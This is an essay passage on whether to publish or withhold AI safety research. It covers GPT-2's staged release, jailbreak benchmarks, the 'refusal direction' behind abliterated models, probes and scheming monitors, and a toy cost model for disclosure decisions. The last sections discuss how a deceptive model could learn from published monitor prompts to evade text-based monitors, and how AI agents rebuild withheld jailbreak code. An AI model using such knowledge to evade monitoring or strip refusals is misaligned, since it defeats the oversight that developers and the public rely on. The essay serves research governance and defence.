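Hiring attackers to test the work before publication protects a team from surprises, as it would have done with Barton-Cooper's generator. But testing takes time, and a failed attack proves little. A successful attack shows only what attackers could do with the work, so the team still has to judge whether they could do the same without it.

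Withholding the code or trained parts is popular because it takes the team almost no effort. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half of them, 27 papers, withheld their source code or prompts. Only four of those 27 also disclosed a flaw, offered controlled access or gave defenders specific advice, so for most of them withholding material was the only real precaution.

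In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models against known jailbreaks for the industry consortium MLCommons. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. They published an overall result for each model, and results for each kind of harm averaged across the models. They withheld the prompts, templates and code, and did not say which jailbreaks they had used. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged each item by the worst harm that releasing it could realistically cause. They were also concerned that developers could train on published test prompts and score well without making their models safer. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can ask to see the withheld material, though only one member organisation had reviewed the attacks by the time of publication.

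When researchers withhold evidence, readers have to take the results on trust. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. They propose that authors who can't publish their evidence should show it to confidential reviewers. If even that is too dangerous, the authors could still describe their result, but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This is fair, because a team can keep its evidence secret but doesn't get the credit that open evidence would earn.

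Tiered access, which IBBIS uses for the redesigned toxins, reduces this burden, but someone has to decide what goes in each tier. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes giving this decision to a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the project and an outside subject expert. For each restriction, the committee would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether editing it would be enough, how restricted it should be, and when to review the restriction. A public log would show that the restriction exists and who signed it, and outsiders could appeal to a new committee. A small team would find this slow, but it could set a review date without forming a committee.

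Saying nothing about a result keeps it from attackers only until someone else finds it. Defenders get no warning, and nobody can tell whether the decision was reasonable. Silence makes most sense when even announcing that the result exists would tell attackers where to look and defenders could not act on the news. Such cases are rare, because even a vague warning can prompt a company to test its own system.

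### GPT-2 and the staged release

The best-known staged release in AI began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a paper and a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work.

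OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, four outside research groups studied the larger versions. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

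Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI found people discussing the idea, but most had little technical understanding and nobody seemed to be building anything. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning had apparently attracted some interest in misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

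Other groups soon replicated GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy it was. By November, other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI finished its release schedule mainly to give the field a complete example to learn from.

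GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence about whether staging prevents harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse at any stage, but the model may have been of little use to attackers. The company also acknowledged that it could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing. The case is better evidence that a delay can produce useful information if someone is paid to look for it. During GPT-2's nine-month delay, that information came from the Cornell and Middlebury studies.

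Staged release also suited GPT-2 better than it suits most safety research. A language model can be released in a smaller, less dangerous version first, but the refusal direction has no smaller version. A team would have to release the parts separately, perhaps the finding first and the code some months later, and each release would reveal much about the next.

During the delay, OpenAI had to negotiate access with each partner separately, and researchers without an agreement had to wait. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because researchers who fear losing access may soften their criticism. Leaks can also end a staged release early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as an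 online service.

With the last GPT-2 model, OpenAI published a detector that recognised GPT-2's writing about 95% of the time. The company said that publishing it would help people evade detection. But as with the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested, the detector was weak, so there was little reason to keep it secret. OpenAI didn't think it was accurate enough to use alone. In August, the company had estimated that a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and a simpler detector's accuracy had fallen to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on product reviews.

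Restricting a model over fears of misuse was controversial in 2019. By April 2026 it was becoming routine, according to TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), which cites limits on GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from software security. OpenAI spoke of "responsible disclosure", and its critics replied that secrecy never works for long. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that neither side could assume these lessons apply to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically, and because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

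Misuse of AI often exploits something harder to patch than software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, a useful habit that can't be changed quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

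Their account of who benefits is more useful today than that general conclusion. The people who gain most from a paper can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. An expert who could have made the discovery alone gains little, and someone who can't understand the paper gains nothing. Publishing an idea helps strong researchers who had not thought of it, publishing code helps people who could not have written it, and publishing trained weights helps those who can't afford the computing power. The refusal direction fits this account well. Nanda was thinking of people who could already fine-tune a model, but the demand came from hobbyists who needed a notebook and a tutorial.

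Shevlane and Dafoe also warned about detectors. Grover was a program that wrote fake news, and its developers ran its articles through their own detector. The articles that the detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless the developers retrained it on many new examples. Anyone with a free copy of a detector can filter their output the same way.

Their pessimism applies to some safety tools more than others. A company can change the safeguards on its own servers in a day, so a jailbreak of a hosted model is more like a software flaw than an imitated voice. A jailbreak of a downloaded model is harder to defend against than either, since people can at least protect themselves from voice imitation by learning to call back before sending money. The two authors also considered only the effects on security, not scientific progress, which Nanda considered the largest effect of the refusal-direction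 paper.

### The debate about publishing interpretability research

Most of the probes and steering vectors in use today came from interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. In April 2023, a year before the refusal direction became public, interpretability researchers argued about whether to publish at all. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan argued that openness lets more people contribute, helps newcomers find work, and makes authors more careful because they expect readers. Their main worry was that a better understanding of models would help companies build more powerful ones sooner. Two papers aimed at improving models had already cited an Anthropic interpretability study as a core motivation.

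They recommended sharing the riskiest insights only with a few trusted people at first. Less risky results could go on a specialist forum, then into a public preprint, and finally to a large conference. Each step would reach more readers, but a smaller share of them would be safety researchers. They considered detection methods such as probes fairly low-risk.

Nanda, who contributed a reply, was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish it, because a team with a result too harmful to share should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another contributor, agreed that it may often be better to avoid such work. But researchers can follow that advice only if they see the danger in advance, which neither Arditi and colleagues nor Barton-Cooper did.

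Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of caution about advanced AI, wanted a large community of interpretability researchers who would share findings freely with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He admitted that this would take "magic coordination powers". In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he granted that secrecy slows research and guessed that the field was not yet close to a dangerous insight. But he argued that if researchers ever understand models well enough to make them safe, they will probably learn how to make them much more capable along the way, and will need to have stopped publishing by then.

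Some commenters answered that far more people work on making AI powerful than on understanding it, so a published insight helps the smaller group proportionally more. Others thought the larger group would make more use of it. They disagree about whether an insight helps safety in a way that it doesn't help other work. Nobody had much evidence, because interpretability had not yet helped either group much.

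Almost all of this concerned faster AI progress rather than attackers, and the two dangers call for different precautions. An insight that makes models cheaper to train could speed up the whole industry but is useless to someone who wants help with a scam. Nanda had suggested that researchers consider whether a result would directly help someone trying to make AI more capable. The refusal direction would not, but it did help attackers, so a team could have applied his test conscientiously and still failed to foresee the thousands of abliterated models. The low rating for probes has the same limitation, since a list of what a probe misses would not speed up AI progress but may help a user evade the probe.

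Hobbhahn's earlier post, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, deals more directly with attackers. It observes that some defences against a pandemic, such as better masks and ventilation, don't help anyone who wants to spread a disease, while other defensive knowledge can make an attack stronger. Linking the accounts behind a campaign of blocked requests is more like the first group, but a method that isolates the part of a model responsible for refusals clearly belongs to the second.

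### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation can make these judgements easier to compare. Let H be the harm over a period such as a year if attackers have a particular component, and let p be the chance that they already have it or will soon find it themselves. Publishing adds harm only if attackers would otherwise lack the component, so the added harm is (1 − p)H on average. Let D be the loss to defenders over the same period if the team withholds the component. Withholding is better when (1 − p)H is greater than D.

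Suppose H is 100 and D is 30, in arbitrary units. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. If p is 0.8, publishing adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm, less than the 30 that defenders would lose, so the team should publish. If p is 0.2, publishing adds 80 units, so the team should withhold. The two choices are equal at p = 0.7.

Much of the disagreement about real cases is over p, the chance that attackers would find the component anyway. Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing, which raises p. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this argument and choose the policy they want the whole field to follow. Ignoring it can change the decision. For example, withholding might be better if attackers have a 40% chance of finding a component by themselves, but publishing might be better if that chance rises to 80% once other researchers' papers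 are counted. A team acting alone should use the 80% because it can't stop other teams from publishing. A conference or funder should use the 40% because it sets rules for many teams and can change what they do.

The model leaves out fixes, timing and ease of use, and each can reverse the answer. Take p = 0.2 again, with H and D spread evenly over twelve months. Suppose the team warns the developer privately, and after three months a fix removes 90% of the remaining harm. Publishing at once gives a loss of 0.8 × (25 + 7.5) = 26, and withholding for the whole year gives a loss of 30. Waiting three months and then publishing gives 7.5 in lost benefit to defenders plus 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 in added harm, for a total of 13.5, the lowest of the three. If there is no fix, as with a downloaded model, the same wait gives a loss of 7.5 + 0.8 × 75 = 67.5, while withholding still gives 30. Delay is therefore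 most useful when someone uses the time to fix the problem.

Ease of use matters because p varies among attackers. Suppose skilled attackers account for 40 of the 100 units of harm and have a 90% chance of managing without the publication, while unskilled ones account for 60 and have a 30% chance. Publishing adds 0.1 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 46 units of harm, so the team should withhold. A team that thought only about skilled attackers would set p at 0.9 for everyone, expect 10 units of added harm, and publish. Nanda made this kind of mistake about demand for the refusal direction.

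H also has a narrower meaning here than harm in general. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) summarises a paper in which Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn that the methods developers use to block dangerous answers also let governments and companies suppress legitimate ones. Their examples include Chinese models that avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Keeping the methods secret would do little to prevent this, because a government or large developer can hire people to work them out. Ball and Hackemann instead want tests that reveal what a model has been built to withhold.

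### The cases, component by component

The table applies the test to separate parts of each case. The ratings are rough judgements made with hindsight, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Component | Chance attackers get it anyway (p) | Harm if they have it (H) | Loss to defenders if withheld (D) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction: the finding | High | Moderate | High | Publish |
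| Refusal direction: working code | High once the finding is public | Moderate | Low | Close |
| Steering that weakens refusals: finding and correction | High | Low | High | Publish |
| Production probes: the design | High | Low | Moderate | Publish |
| Production probes: current threshold and known misses | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Withhold |
| Production probes: training data from real users | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Withhold or vet |
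| Scheming monitors: results and finished prompts | High | Low | Moderate | Publish |
| Scheming monitors: the generator's prompt | Moderate | High | Low | Withhold |
| AISI's attack: the central idea | Unknown | High | High | Unclear |
| AISI's attack: code and attack strings | Low but rising | High | Moderate | Withhold for now |
| Cryptographic weaknesses: the methods | Low but rising | Very high | Low, as replacements exist | Withhold for now |
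| Bird flu: the methods | Low | Very high | High | Vet |
| Redesigned toxins: sequences and code | Moderate | High | Moderate | Vet |
| GPT-2: the full model | High within months | Low | Moderate | Publish |

Releasing one part of a publication changes p for the next. The code for the refusal direction mostly subtracts one average from another, so anyone who could program could write it once they knew the idea. Withholding it would have delayed the tutorials by weeks at most. AISI's idea left a skilled reader with much more to do, so withholding the code protected more. A team should therefore estimate p for each withheld part as though attackers had already read the rest of the paper.

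The decision to publish AISI's central idea depends on p, the number with the least evidence behind it. If H is 100 and D is 50, publishing is right when p is above 0.5. Davies and colleagues believed that sophisticated attackers were probably close to the same idea, which would put p above 0.5, but outsiders can't check this.

Tiered access can settle a close case by lowering D. Suppose H is 100, p is 0.5 and D is 60, because flu laboratories need a withheld method. Publishing adds 50, which is less than D, so it is the better choice. If a trustworthy committee can get the method to most of those laboratories, D might fall to 15, and the team should keep the method from everyone else. The 2011 biosecurity board recommended this kind of restricted access, but no such committee existed, so D stayed high.

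### When AI can rebuild the missing parts

Every estimate of p is rising as AI systems get better at turning a description into a working program. The agents that Fang and colleagues tested took under half an hour on average to rebuild a published jailbreak. *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a system that converts the methods in public jailbreak papers into reusable tests, and its developers acknowledge that it may also make attacks easier to reproduce and run in bulk.

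Both systems start from what a paper includes. Recovering a detail that the researchers deliberately left out is harder. There is no well-documented case of an AI system doing it for a safety paper, but it would be unwise to rely on that for long. Suppose attackers using AI have a 5% chance each month of rebuilding a withheld component. The chance that they have it passes 70% after about two years, or in under six months if the monthly chance is 20%. In the first example above, with H at 100 and D at 30, secrecy does more harm than good once that chance passes 70%.

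Withholding some components will delay attackers longer than withholding others. An agent can rebuild attack code by trial and error if it can run each attempt against a model and see whether it worked. Downloaded models allow unlimited attempts, while a company can close the account of anyone who triggers its safeguards too often. Trial and error cannot reproduce conversations that a company collected from its own users.

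Faster rebuilding also lowers D. If an agent can recreate the code from a paper in an afternoon, a university group testing its own classifier can do that too, so withholding the code protects less but also hinders defenders less. Whether to release the code will then matter less than whether to publish the idea.

A team can estimate p before publishing by giving the draft paper to a strong coding agent for a week and measuring how much of the withheld part it recovers. If the agent succeeds, withholding offers little protection. If it fails, the team would be justified in withholding that part for a few months, then should repeat the test with a newer agent.

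### When the reader is a model

Developers train language models on public text, which can include papers about how to monitor them. Hobbhahn and Chan listed this among the lesser reasons for caution in 2023. They also worried that companies would train models against published tests for deception until the models passed without becoming honest, and suggested holding some tests in reserve.

The tradeoff changes when the attacker is a deceptive model, which can learn from anything published and needs no tutorial. Vetting researchers doesn't prevent this if one of them later posts the material online. But knowing about a monitor doesn't always enable a model to evade it. A model that knows another model will check its written work for suspicious remarks can leave them out. To evade a probe, it would have to change its own activations while still doing the forbidden task, and a description of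 the probe isn't enough to learn how. Published prompts for text-based monitors, such as those in the scheming-monitor paper, are therefore probably more useful to a deceptive model than the design of a probe.

Developers could remove such papers from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this kind of filtering to keep dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight models and so make them safer, because fine-tuning quickly removes other safeguards. The researcher Kyle O'Brien is studying how much discussion of AI safety, including methods for controlling and testing models, appears in popular training datasets, and hopes to find out how models behave without it.

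Filtering monitoring research out of training data will make a model worse at helping researchers build monitors, which is one of the main things safety teams want from AI. A model with web access can also look up what was filtered out. Developers can block particular sites, but Hobbhahn and Chan expected some material to get through every such filter.

A team could publish a monitor's design but keep its settings, test cases and known misses private, as companies can with probes. This would also keep the most useful details from a model. But outsiders couldn't rerun the tests, so the team would need to give at least one independent group access to them. Such checks are rare. In a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim.
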